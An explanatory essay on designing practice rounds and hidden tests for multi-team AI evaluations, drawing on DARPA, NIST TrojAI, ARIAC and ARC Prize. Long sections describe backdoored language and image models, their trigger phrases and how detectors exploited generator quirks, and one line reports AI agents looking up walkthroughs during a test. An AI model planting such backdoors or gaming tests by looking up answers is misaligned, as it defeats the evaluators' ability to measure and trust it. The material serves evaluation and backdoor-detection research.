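# How closely practice scenarios should resemble the hidden test in multi-team AI evaluations

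## Practice rounds, hidden tests and three ways to relate them

In a multi-team AI evaluation, one organisation tests systems that several teams have built for the same task. Research agencies, standards bodies and prize foundations run these evaluations. Two of the main organisers in the United States are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The usual plan is called the Common Task Framework. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) lists its parts: public training data, competitors working on one task, and a referee who runs every entry on test data that the competitors never receive and reports the score.

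The *evaluator* is the organisation that writes or holds the official test and runs the teams' systems on it. The official test is a *hidden test* because the evaluator keeps its scenarios from the teams until their systems run on them. Before the hidden test, many evaluators hold a *practice round*, often called a "dry run", whose scores do not count or count less. The evaluator has to choose the scenarios for this round. It usually has a *scenario generator*, which is a program, a set of templates or a writing procedure that produces the test scenarios. It can draw the practice scenarios from that generator, alter the generator first, or write simpler scenarios without it.

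DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) shows how the steps fit into a calendar. It called for proposals for software that makes decisions in battlefield triage, the sorting of casualties when there is not enough care for all of them at once. DARPA wanted some teams to describe how trusted medics decide, others to build the algorithms, and a separate team to evaluate both. The algorithms would have to handle unfamiliar scenarios. In the first phase, the evaluation team was to try out its metrics by month 12, hold a dry run by month 16 and finish the final test by month 19. DARPA would then decide at month 21 whether to go ahead with the second phase. The evaluation team also had to deliver a written report 45 days after each event. A team that waited for the dry-run report would have had about six weeks to fix any problems before the month-19 deadline.

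### Why evaluators hide the test

The oldest and still the main reason for keeping test data secret is that a system can do well on questions it has seen before without being able to do the task. NIST (2026), introducing its new AI Technology Evaluation programme in July, lists the danger of test data ending up in training data first, then adds that some data owners do not want their material made public and that a neutral third party should hold the test. Secrecy can also be a legal matter. In one fingerprint-matching evaluation, the images fall under the Privacy Act, so NIST gives participants no access to the test data before, during or after the test, and offers them similar public data to prepare with. A newer worry is that AI agents can search for answers during a test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found models looking up walkthroughs of public hacking exercises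 online.

An evaluator can send teams the questions and keep the answers secret. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) reported that all the major organisers worked this way at the time, and argued for sending the algorithms to the data instead. Some datasets are too large to send, some are too private, and some change too fast for a fixed copy to be much use.

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on finding hidden backdoors in AI models, had a further reason not to use a take-home test. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that it would have let researchers watch over their own algorithms, but also step in by hand or even solve the problems themselves. People looking through the inputs and outputs might also have worked out how the backdoors behaved. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens say that, in contests generally,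 teams that submit code know less about the make-up of the test than teams that can see its questions.

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, teams now hand in code, and administrators build it into a container, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run (DARPA, 2026). The container runs beside the evaluator's software on the network of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The evaluator's software sends it input data and collects its predictions as messages. But research code, as Reese and colleagues observe, is often written as if its author will be there to run it. On someone else's machine, a missing library or a misspelt field name can make an entry fail even when its method is good. A practice round should at least catch such faults.

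The benefit of keeping test data secret is less certain than the popularity of the practice suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where participants could repeatedly check their progress against one set of test data. The final ranking depended on a separate *holdout set*, a further hidden set that an evaluator runs rarely or only once, and which the Kaggle organisers used once. If people had fitted their systems to the first set, their scores should have dropped on the second, but mostly they did not. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, goes further, saying that benchmarks worked even though machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock them away.

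The Kaggle evidence has a gap that matters for practice rounds, though. The two sets usually come from one pool, so a team that had learned the quirks of the pool, rather than the particular items, would do well on both. Comparing the scores would not reveal this.

### One triage scenario, three practice rounds

Suppose an evaluator wants to test software that decides whom to treat first. In one case from the evaluator's generator, a roadside bomb has injured five soldiers, the only medic has two tourniquets, and a helicopter with room for two will land in twelve minutes. The software receives each soldier's pulse, breathing and visible wounds in a structured file and returns one action at a time from a fixed list (examine, treat, tag, evacuate). Its score is the share of its actions that a panel of experienced medics would also have taken.

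The generator is set to put between three and eight casualties in a scene, give one in five of them internal bleeding that shows only as a rising pulse, and always land the helicopter between minute ten and minute fifteen. These are *test parameters*, settings that a team could exploit if it knew them. For example, a team that knew when the helicopter could land could write software that spends the first nine minutes on treatment and never prepares anyone for an earlier flight.

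With *same-generator practice*, the evaluator runs the generator again and hands out twenty cases that won't appear in the test. A team that scores 70% on them can expect to score near 70% on the test, apart from chance variation and the effect of any tuning to those twenty cases. The team can also count what the cases contain and find that about a fifth of the roughly one hundred casualties are bleeding internally, and that no helicopter arrives before minute ten.

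In *shifted practice*, the practice cases deliberately differ from the hidden test in some way. They might take place in a collapsed building, with crushed limbs, dust in the lungs and an ambulance coming by road, while the file layout, list of actions and scoring stay the same. The team learns whether its software can ration care in that general kind of situation, but not how often bomb victims bleed internally, and a practice score of 70% might become 50% or 80% on the hidden test. The evaluator could also keep the bombings and change the difficulty, for example by limiting each scene to three casualties.

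A *schematic stand-in* is much simpler. Casualty A and casualty B both have a pulse of 80 and "injury 1", and "vehicle 1" arrives at minute one. Every field has a value and every action is available, but there are no medical decisions to make. The evaluator reports only whether the replies were valid, so full marks show that the software is connected.

A team cannot tell from the name "dry run" which of these it will get. For TrojAI, NIST's *Round 0 (Dry Run)* was same-generator practice, offering 200 AI models from the same distribution as the first official round, with the answers included. Yet the public record for the data, *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset*, describes an early test of the infrastructure and instructs researchers not to use the data for research. At the seventh Message Understanding Conference, a government-backed evaluation of software that extracts facts from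 news text, the dry run was about air crashes and the formal run was about missile launches (Chinchor, 2001, *Message Understanding Conference (MUC) 7*).

### Format, running conditions and content

*Representativeness* is how closely practice scenarios match the hidden test. They can match it in format (the interface, files and action names), in running conditions (such as time limits, hardware and the number of systems running at once) and in content (the subjects, the difficulty, how often each sort of case appears and what earns points). The three practice rounds in the triage example share a format but differ in content. Evaluators can choose the running conditions separately. For example, they can run schematic stand-ins on a fully loaded server, or let teams try same-generator cases on a laptop with no time limit.

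*Integration testing* checks that a team's system installs, connects, runs and returns valid output on the evaluator's equipment. The practice data needs to match the hidden test in little more than format. In NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024), teams ran their containers on a validation set before submitting them, and NIST would then run the same containers on the same set to see whether the output agreed. This comparison requires neither difficult recordings nor correct answers. The check has to run on the evaluator's machines, but it need not reproduce the conditions of the official run. Jobs on TrojAI's debugging server could last 30 minutes, compared with 36 hours in the official run, according to NIST's *System Architecture* page. Content can sometimes cause failures too. A program that handles two casualties may run out of memory with eight, or fail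 when a field that was always filled in the practice data is blank.

A *rehearsal* reproduces the test's format and the conditions of the test day, including timing, load, staff and scoring. In the triage example, a reply that takes four seconds when one team has the server to itself may take forty when twelve teams share it, long enough for a soldier to miss the helicopter. A rehearsal can reveal that fault even if the injuries are unrealistic, as long as the files are as large as the real ones and need as much processing.

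Most of what a team can learn about the test comes through content, though details such as action names and time limits also reveal a little. An action called "give blood" shows that blood will be available, and a two-second limit on replies rules out some slow methods. But only content shows which injuries occur, how often they occur, how hard they are to spot and which decisions the scoring rewards, so a team that has seen only casualties A and B knows none of these things.

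### Better forecasts give more away

A practice score predicts a test score when both depend on the same things. In the triage case, those are the mix of injuries, the difficulty and the scoring rule, which a team can also study and tune its software to. So teams learn the most about the test from the practice round that best predicts it. An evaluator can reduce this conflict by running cases from the test's generator without showing them to teams, and returning only a score. The Kaggle results suggest that even many such scores need not do much damage. But a team that sees only its score has little idea why it did well or badly, so it learns little from the practice.

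The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on puzzles meant to show whether AI can learn unfamiliar tasks, firmly favours public puzzles that reveal less about the hidden test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it argues that keeping test puzzles private no longer protects a benchmark if the public ones are too similar. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process for millions of puzzles. The private puzzles are then largely familiar, even though none has leaked. The foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, by accident or by design. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for turning numbers into colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour scheme. This is good evidence that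 the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

For its third benchmark the foundation therefore published 25 environments, which are small games without instructions, and kept 110 private. The public ones are easier, and the private ones deliberately come from a different distribution, with little overlap in how the games work. This is shifted practice. Researchers built harnesses (software that wraps a model and steers it) around three of the public environments, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on public environments the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't give a failure rate, but a team that had seen only the 97.1% result would have overestimated how ready it was.

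The foundation wants to measure how systems deal with the unfamiliar, so it has reason to treat almost any preparation as contamination. An evaluator of triage software also wants scores that reflect ability more than coaching, and would like to use an expensive hidden test more than once. But it needs the practice round to go well too, because a test day lost to crashes produces no measurements, and mistakes in its own scenarios and scoring tend to surface only when real systems run on them. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens add that a trial stage can lower the risk of data leaks, and that eliminating some entrants at that stage can make the choice of a winner depend less on overfitting. CAISI points out that sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, while keeping the rest hidden, can help third parties look for cheating and check the conditions of a test.

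Teams can want to know whether they are ready without wanting to cheat. They may have spent a year and a half on a system whose funding depends on the result. If the test requires a kind of decision that nobody described to them, it partly measures how well they guessed what would be tested.

It is not always bad for a team to learn the frequencies in the test. If one in five casualties really does bleed internally after a roadside bomb, software tuned to that rate will be more useful to a medic. But if a programmer typed in 0.2 because it was a round number, the team has tuned its system to a quirk of the generator, and the score will overstate how useful the system is. Evaluators often do not know the true rate, so they cannot easily tell these cases apart and have some reason to be careful with content. They have much less reason to be careful with format, since a team can know every field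 name in the file without knowing whom to treat first.

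## Schematic stand-ins for checking that software runs

A practice round that only has to check format can be very small. NIST checked entries to TrojAI on as little as one file. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started this programme in 2020 and had NIST run the tests. The teams built detectors, programs that examine an AI model trained by someone else and estimate the probability that it contains a hidden backdoor, or "trojan". In the first rounds, the models classified pictures of made-up traffic signs. A poisoned model read the signs correctly until a coloured polygon on one of them made it give a wrong answer. Each scenario in the hidden test was a whole AI model, and in the first official round a detector had to process a hundred of them with nobody from its team present.

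### How a submission reached the leaderboard

Each team started from example code that NIST supplied and packed its detector into a container. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST chose the container software Singularity because it needs no administrator rights and produces a single file, which is easy to copy and archive. The team uploaded this file to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account. The file's name had to give the round and the dataset. When NIST opened several leaderboards at once, Majurski's *Leaderboard Updates* (2022) announced new warnings for misnamed files.

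NIST's security policy allowed no incoming connections, so its software had to check for new files itself, about every ten minutes. When it found one, it put the job in a queue, copied the container into a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own share of processors, memory and storage) and cut that machine off from the internet. NIST did not vet the containers, so the isolation protected its own network as well as the hidden models.

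The test software then ran the container once for each suspect model, and the container had to write one number between 0 and 1 to a file. According to NIST's *Submission*, a missing or unreadable result counts as 0.5.

That rule can make a broken program hard to spot. NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over all models. Lower scores were better. An answer of 0.5 scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whether or not the model is poisoned. A container that crashes on all hundred models therefore gets the same score as a working detector that answers 0.5 every time. Because the score can't distinguish the two, NIST's *Results* also lists launch errors, parsing errors and running time in separate columns.

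At the end of a job, the test software updated a public web page and put logs and plots in a folder shared only with the team. The search for new files and the page update each ran every ten minutes, so a team could wait up to twenty minutes, on top of the upload, the queue and the run, to learn that it had misspelt a file path. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this was slow and say teams should ideally do most of their debugging on their own machines.

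### The Smoke Test Server and Round 0

"Smoke test" is engineers' slang for a quick first run to see whether something fails at once. NIST's Smoke Test Server used the same physical hardware and software as its evaluation server. It had its own queue, so quick checks did not wait behind official jobs, and a time limit of 30 minutes instead of 36 hours. It also had far less data. In the first official round, according to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the evaluation server ran each detector on the 100 hidden models, while the Smoke Test Server ran it on two models from the public training set.

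Those two models were real training examples, so this was not strictly a schematic stand-in, but it worked as one because the score did not show how good a detector was. The answers were public, and even a detector guessing at random gets both models right a quarter of the time. The organisers also treated it as a software check. For the second round, Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Testing Model Versioning on STS*, asked the funded teams to resubmit their first-round detectors, upgraded to version 1.6 of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and told them not to worry about bad performance because the only question was whether the programs ran without errors.

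Public data has another advantage here, which I would expect most teams to value more than the short queue.

On the evaluation server, NIST suppressed everything a container printed, because a program could otherwise copy details of the hidden models into its log. The Smoke Test Server held nothing secret, so teams could read their own error messages there. Majurski said the aim for feedback from official runs was useful analysis "without providing too much information". A team whose program fails only on hidden data is worse off. On Grand Challenge, a platform for medical-imaging contests, reamatchka (2024), in *Logs for unsuccessful test submission*, reported that a container had passed the sanity check and the validation phase but failed on the test set, and asked the organisers for the error log.

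Round 0, the dry run before the first official round, was a larger exercise. The evaluation server ran detectors on all 200 of the round's public models, twice as many as in the first hidden test, while the Smoke Test Server used only the first model. This could show whether NIST's evaluation system and a team's container would keep working through a long job.

The official record gives no reason for its warning against using Round 0 for research. A likely reason is that NIST did not guarantee, as it did for later datasets, that these models classified more than 99% of their images correctly. A poorly trained model misreads signs even without a trojan, and Reese and colleagues say that detectors mistook ordinary errors for trojans throughout the programme. A team that tuned its detector on Round 0 might therefore have built one that detected poor training instead of trojans. Still, the models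 came from the distribution on which NIST would soon score the teams, so the teams had good reason to study them.

### Faults that a short run catches and misses

The table assumes a run like TrojAI's smoke test, with one or two public models on the evaluator's own machine.

| Fault | Does the short run reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Missing library or wrong library version | Yes, if the program needs it for these models |
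| Wrong file name or unreadable output | Yes |
| Crash at start-up | Yes |
| Attempt to use the internet | Yes, if the attempt happens on these models |
| Too slow for the full test | Only if someone multiplies the running time |
| Too little memory for the largest input | Only if the short run includes an input of that size |
| Crash on an unusual input | Rarely |
| Input misread without an error | No |
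| Weak performance | No |
| Mistakes in the evaluator's answers | No |

Slowness is the simplest fault that a smoke test can miss. Suppose a detector needs 25 minutes per model and passes a smoke test with one model and a 30-minute limit. The hidden test in one object-detection round of 2022 had 144 models, and in 36 hours this detector would finish 86 of them. The other 58 would each count as 0.5. The team could have predicted this from the running time in its smoke test if it knew the number of hidden models and its one model was typical. An evaluator can also check for this problem by running the same public model 144 times, which takes machine time but reveals no new content.

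Memory use depends on the size of each model, since NIST started a new container for each one. TrojAI's models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the largest would fill 36 of the 40 gigabytes on the graphics card listed in NIST's current documentation before any analysis began. A detector could therefore run on a smaller practice model and still run out of memory in the test.

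Such failures happen even after much fuller practice. *AutoML @ NeurIPS 2018 challenge* (2019) describes a contest in which participants submitted programs that had to build machine-learning models without human help. The organisers ran each participant's last successful program from the feedback phase on five new, hidden datasets, and several of the top-ranked programs failed. When the organisers reran them offline, some finished but used far more computing resources than the contest allowed. Their earlier success had shown that they could handle the feedback-phase datasets within the limits, but it was little evidence that they could handle larger or more awkward ones.

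A short run misses unusual inputs because it contains so few inputs. TrojAI's first official round used three network architectures, so a smoke test with two models left at least one architecture untested. A detector that looked up a layer by name could pass the smoke test and then crash on every model with an untested architecture.

Debugging cases are less likely to reveal faults triggered by rarer inputs. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation for Magnetic Resonance Guided* (Wahid, Dede and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in outlining tumours on scans, with two cases for debugging and 50 for the final test. If a program crashes on 2% of cases, the debugging cases have about a 4% chance of revealing the fault, while the final test has about a 64% chance of triggering it. Such a fault was plausible in this contest because some patients' main tumour had disappeared by the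 middle of treatment, and a program that divides by the tumour's volume would fail on those scans.

Some faults produce no error. TrojAI's sample images stored their colours in the order red, green, blue, but the suspect models took blue, green, red as input. A detector that did not swap them would run normally and return a valid probability, even though every model had been given images with red and blue reversed. A team could catch this only by comparing its results with known answers on a reasonable number of models, which it could do on its own computers with the training set.

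The evaluator can make mistakes too. In the first official round, a bug left four of the 1,000 training models and two of the 100 hidden ones labelled "poisoned" although they contained no trigger. Neither smoke-test model was mislabelled, and a run that ignores the score would not have exposed a wrong label anyway. The two wrong hidden labels could raise a perfect detector's score from 0.01 to about 0.10. If the detector gave the right answer 99% probability for every model, each wrong label would carry a penalty of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and together they would add about 0.09 to its average.

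### ARIAC's self-test

TrojAI's teams could run their containers on their own machines, but NIST kept the queue, the virtual machines and the hidden models to itself. In another NIST competition, the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), teams can run almost the whole evaluation themselves. They write software that controls robot arms in a simulated factory, where a part may fall from the gripper or an urgent order may interrupt the current one. Anyone can download the simulator, so NIST needs to hide little more than the files that specify what happens in each official trial.

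NIST's *Automated Evaluation Overview* describes the steps for the 2024 competition. A team downloads the competition's container, adds a settings file that points to its own code, and runs one script to build everything and another to start a trial. It can also write its own trials, run each one several times and replay what the robots did. Repeated runs help reveal intermittent faults, which a single smoke test would probably miss. The team also sees errors as they occur, without two ten-minute waits. *Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (2025) describes a similar script for building the evaluator's container at home and reports that it made participants much more efficient at debugging.

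In 2019 ARIAC's organisers told teams that the home setup exactly replicated the official process, and that a system that did not score correctly there would not score correctly in the competition. A system that scores correctly at home can still fail in the competition, because the official trials are new and run on a different machine. In 2024, for example, NIST planned to run the final on a computer with an Nvidia 3070 graphics card, while teams could test at home with another card or none.

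ARIAC's organisers have therefore also offered to check teams' systems themselves. Before the 2019 finals, ARIAC staff spent five days running teams' systems on the competition machine and helping to fix what failed. They used sample trials and withheld the 15 finals scenarios. The deadline for this dry run was 10 May and final entries were due on 12 May, which left time to correct a file path but little time to redesign a slow program. Later editions left longer gaps. NIST's *Rules* for 2022 put a week between the end of the smoke tests and the final deadline, and *ARIAC 2025 Registration Open* put 25 days between the smoke-test deadline and the final one.

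### What a stand-in still discloses

TrojAI's smoke test revealed nothing about the hidden models because the models it used were already public. Evaluators without a suitable public set need another source. Wahid and colleagues took their two debugging cases from the 52 they had held back, which used up about 4% of their test. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) describes a more laborious solution, from a contest in finding dividing cells in tumour images. The organisers knew that containers would bring technical failures, but worried that teams would tune their systems to any practice scores. They therefore prepared images from four domains that did not appear in the final test, and allowed one run a day for two weeks. The shifted practice set served as a stand-in, and the organisers thought the extra work justified.

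A stand-in's interface can reveal part of the test even if the stand-in has no real content. In TrojAI's first four rounds, the test software passed each container the suspect model and a folder of sample pictures. The fifth round added a field for a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model, and the samples became text files. Anyone who read the list of fields could see that the test had moved from images to language. By the tenth round, another field pointed to the clean data into which NIST had inserted the triggers, so teams knew that their detectors would have clean examples for comparison. This did NIST little harm because it published training models and a description of each round anyway, but the tokenizer field would have spoiled the surprise for an evaluator who wanted to keep the move to language secret.

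Publishing a scenario's limits can reveal more about the hidden test than publishing its name. Under ARIAC's 2022 rules, up to three parts would drop from the gripper in a dropped-part trial. A team could write software that stops checking for drops after the third, which would save time in the competition but be a bad idea in a factory. The same rules said that scenarios "may include, but are not limited to" the listed types, which at least made it risky to prepare only for those.

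An evaluator can make this kind of tuning harder by publishing wider limits than the test uses. In the triage example, the hidden test has three to eight casualties. The evaluator could announce that software must accept one to twenty, then write stand-ins for edge cases: one casualty, twenty casualties, a missing pulse, a very long description of a wound. The injuries can be nonsense. These stand-ins would catch more crashes than two typical scenes from the generator, and a team that studied them wouldn't learn the usual number of casualties or how often they bleed internally.

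Wider limits do have drawbacks for the teams. They may spend weeks making their software handle twenty casualties at once, or give up a slower but better method that would have coped with eight. The evaluator also has to keep its promise not to exceed the published limits, because software built for twenty casualties can handle a ninth but may crash on a twenty-first.

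## Practice scenarios from the same generator as the test

A smoke test shows a team that its program runs, but not whether it will score 40% or 90% on the hidden test. To predict its score, the team needs practice scenarios with real content. If these come from the same generator as the test, the simplest forecast is that the team will score about the same on both. The reliability of this forecast depends on how many scenarios the team ran and what else it used them for.

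### The margin on a practice score

When practice scenarios come from the same generator as the hidden test, the practice round and the test are both samples of the very large number of scenarios it can produce. A system's success rate on the practice sample is an *unbiased* estimate of its success rate over all of those scenarios. If the evaluator repeated the practice round many times with new scenarios, the average score would approach the true rate.

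The score from a single practice round can still be far from the system's true success rate, p. If the n scenarios are independent and each is simply right or wrong, the typical error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, 20 scenarios give √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 8.9 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, a margin of plus or minus 17.5 points, so this system could easily score 65% or 95%. The margin is about 8 points with 100 scenarios and 5 points with 246. In general, halving the margin requires four times as many scenarios.

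The hidden test is a sample too, so the gap between a practice score and a test score varies more than either score does alone. If our 80% system practises on 20 scenarios and is tested on 100, the 95% margin on the gap is about 19 points. With 100 scenarios in each, the margin is still about 11 points, so a team that scores 80% in practice and 70% on the test may just have been unlucky.

These margins are too narrow if the scenarios resemble one another. Suppose the generator has four templates and fills each with five sets of numbers. A system that misreads one template may fail all five scenarios built from it, and the practice round then gives little more information than four scenarios would. Counting casualties instead of scenes in the triage example would cause the same problem, since everyone in a scene shares one medic and one helicopter.

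The forecast also becomes biased once the team has tuned its system on the scenarios. For example, a team might build ten versions, each with a true success rate of 80%, run them all on the same 20 scenarios and report the best score. If the versions fail independently, that score will average about 93%. Versions of one program usually share many failures, so the real inflation would be smaller. But teams also fix their failures one by one, which inflates the score further.

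The usual remedy is to set some scenarios aside and run them only at the end. This works less well when a team has few scenarios. Setting aside ten of 20 leaves only ten for practice, and the resulting forecast is unbiased but has a margin of error of 25 points.

### TrojAI's training, test and holdout sets

In TrojAI, the practice scenarios were a public training set with the answers included. Reese and colleagues explain that for each round, NIST built a collection of clean and poisoned models and split it into training, test and holdout sets. NIST published the training set and kept the test set on its own server, where teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. It also kept the holdout set, which it first used to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

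NIST could not turn out thousands more models whenever a team wanted a better forecast, because even the simpler image models took five to ten hours each to train on a high-end graphics card. The sizes of the sets in seven rounds show how much the balance between them changed:

| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 (Round 1) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
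| Image classification, February 2021 (Round 4) | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | none |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

Round 1 had ten training models for every test model, but by October 2024 there were about twelve test models for every training model. NIST shrank the training sets to encourage detectors that a team could adjust to a new kind of model from very few examples. Some later rounds supplied only one clean and one poisoned model. That setup is closer to the position of a buyer who has one suspect model and little to compare it with.

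The change was abrupt in sentiment classification, where models judge whether a text is positive or negative. Teams solved the March 2021 round immediately, and a month later NIST set the same kind of task with 48 training models instead of 1,656.

Apart from size, the sets seem to have been much alike. In Round 4, Reese and colleagues estimated how various properties of a model affected the chance that a detector would judge it correctly. The hidden set a model came from changed detection accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average, roughly what one would expect if NIST had randomly divided a single pool of models among the sets.

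A small training set is a fair way to test whether detectors generalise, but it is nearly useless for forecasting their test scores. In the later rounds, the teams' eleven models gave a margin of error of about 24 points at 80% success, even if a team used all of them for the forecast and none to build the detector. NIST's 136 test models gave a margin of about 7 points, so NIST could measure the detectors reasonably well when the teams barely could.

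### What the Round 1 holdout set could show

NIST counted Round 1 as solved when a detector's cross-entropy on the test set (lower is better) fell below 0.3465, half of what a detector gets by answering 0.5 every time. Five containers from four teams beat it. NIST then ran them on the holdout set and published the results in NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020):

| Container | Holdout cross-entropy | 95% margin | Below 0.3465? |
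|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, 24 July | 0.225 | ± 0.098 | Yes |
| IceTorch, 27 July | 0.233 | ± 0.083 | Yes |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ± 0.117 | Yes |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ± 0.123 | No |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ± 0.127 | No |

The best test score that Reese and colleagues list for any team in this round is 0.303, so all five containers must have scored between 0.303 and 0.3465 on the test set. On the holdout set, three scored better than that range and two scored worse. NIST concluded that the participants had not collectively overfitted the test set, since several teams had also beaten the threshold on the holdout set.

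That is a fair verdict on the group, but it is weak evidence about individual teams. Only IceTorch's two results differ from the threshold by more than their margins of error. On a different hundred models, Perspecta might have failed, and trojaicy and Cassandra-XF might have passed.

The two worse results are weak evidence of overfitting. NIST ran these containers on the holdout set because they had done well on the test set, and some had probably been lucky there. Lucky scores tend to get worse on a second sample even without tuning. An evaluator who treats every drop on a holdout set as a sign of overfitting will wrongly accuse some teams.

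The two mislabelled models in the test set also made it harder to compare with the holdout set, which NIST found was unaffected. If a detector gave each of them a 5% probability of being poisoned, they added about 0.06 to its average. IceTorch's containers did at least 0.07 better on the holdout set than on the test set, so the wrong labels could explain most of that improvement. The wrong labels could also have hidden a similar amount of overfitting.

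NIST later made it easier to see how uncertain the scores were. With the third round, Kulp-McDowall announced that the leaderboard would show 95% confidence intervals for cross-entropy. Organisers of practice rounds could do the same with almost no extra work. A team that sees "80%, give or take 17 points" is less likely to spend a week trying to gain two points.

### Why NIST also ran detectors on the public models

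NIST's software also automatically ran each container submitted for the test on the public training set. The teams already had those models and their answers, so NIST got scores for the same detector on models that the team had studied and on models that it had not.

Comparing a detector's scores on the training, test and holdout sets can show what went wrong. If it does much better on the training set than on the other two, it has probably memorised the public models. If it does about equally well on the training and test sets but much worse on the holdout set, the team has probably learned about the test set from repeated test scores.

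A detector can easily memorise its training models when it works from their weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. One detector that Reese and colleagues describe ranks weights by how well each one separates clean from poisoned training models, then keeps the best thousand. With millions of candidates and a hundred or so labelled models, some weights will separate the two groups by chance and will not help on new models.

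For Round 4, the evaluation team ran detectors on all three sets and tracked the scores across submissions. The joint team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers started with a poor detector. Its next three did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets. The one after that did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and it beat the round.

The evaluation team found no detectors that did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. This agrees with the Kaggle results, where repeated scoring also did less damage than people feared. Later in the programme, researchers combined several detectors into one, which improved performance on the test data, but the improvement did not always carry over to the holdout data.

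An evaluator can make the same kind of comparison for language models, using published practice scenarios in place of the training set. Many teams build on a model that another company has trained, and they can't check whether its training data included last year's practice round. Their system may therefore have been trained on the answers even if the team tuned nothing. The evaluator can generate fresh scenarios with the same settings and run the system on both sets. The two sets should have the same average difficulty, so a clearly higher score on the published one suggests that the system had already been exposed to those scenarios.

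Comparing success rates on practice and fresh scenarios requires many of each. At around 80% success, a five-point gap exceeds the 95% margin of error only when each set has about 500 scenarios. The generator also has to stay the same. If someone writes the fresh scenarios by hand a year later, they may be harder, and the resulting gap will look like an effect of familiarity.

### Learning the generator's habits

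None of these comparisons can reveal a weakness that all the sets share, and the Kaggle evidence had the same gap. Suppose the programmer of the triage generator creates the most badly injured soldier first, then the next worst, and forgets to shuffle the list. Software that treats casualties in file order will score equally high on the practice scenarios, the hidden test and the holdout set, but it will be useless to a medic whose casualties arrive in no particular order.

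TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 had a pattern of this kind. NIST had trained each poisoned model to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model saw this phrase so often during poisoning that it would complete it when given only "mercury". A detector could therefore look for phrases that a model completed with unusually high confidence, without determining what the trojan did.

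Four teams scored a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the twelve test models, where guessing would score 0.5. Each team's detector gave every poisoned model a higher probability of being poisoned than any clean model.

Some of the evaluation researchers then tried these detectors on models that the generator had produced but NIST had not used. To get into the round, a poisoned model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. The US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page explains that NIST set aside some models because they missed such criteria and others because they were extras. In the end, there were 28,235 leftover models and 19,264 in the official sets. The researchers picked a dozen models with less reliable triggers from the April 2024 leftovers. Results varied widely among the four detectors, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing.

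A dozen models is a small sample, so I wouldn't trust the exact scores much, but a drop from perfect to useless is hard to explain by chance. At least one detector had relied on the strong triggers that NIST's entry rule guaranteed. An attacker who needs a trojan to work only occasionally has no reason to make its trigger that strong.

This did not always happen. The researchers ran a similar experiment on the question-answering round of August 2023, using leftover models whose triggers worked much less well than those in the test. Most detectors got only slightly worse, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05, so what they had learned to detect was not just a by-product of strong triggers.

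For the October 2024 round, NIST changed how it made the trojans. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the response now varied with the conversation. A poisoned model might answer a question correctly and then advertise a made-up product related to it. Teams had 11 training models, almost as many as in April, yet every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time, so they often gave a high probability to the wrong answer. NIST changed other things between the rounds, and the new trojans may simply have been harder to find. But April's perfect scores were clearly a poor guide to how well teams could find trojans in language models generally.

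It can be hard to tell a test-maker's habit from a legitimate clue. In many later rounds, NIST made its models by taking a public model and training it a little further. One detector subtracted the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect model and examined the difference. This step raised its ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in the question-answering round of 2023. The detector was exploiting how NIST had made the models, but a real attacker could do the same by downloading a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, poisoning it and uploading it again under a similar name. A buyer who recognises the original can also subtract its weights. The method fails when the attacker trains a model from scratch, which NIST did whenever it had the resources.

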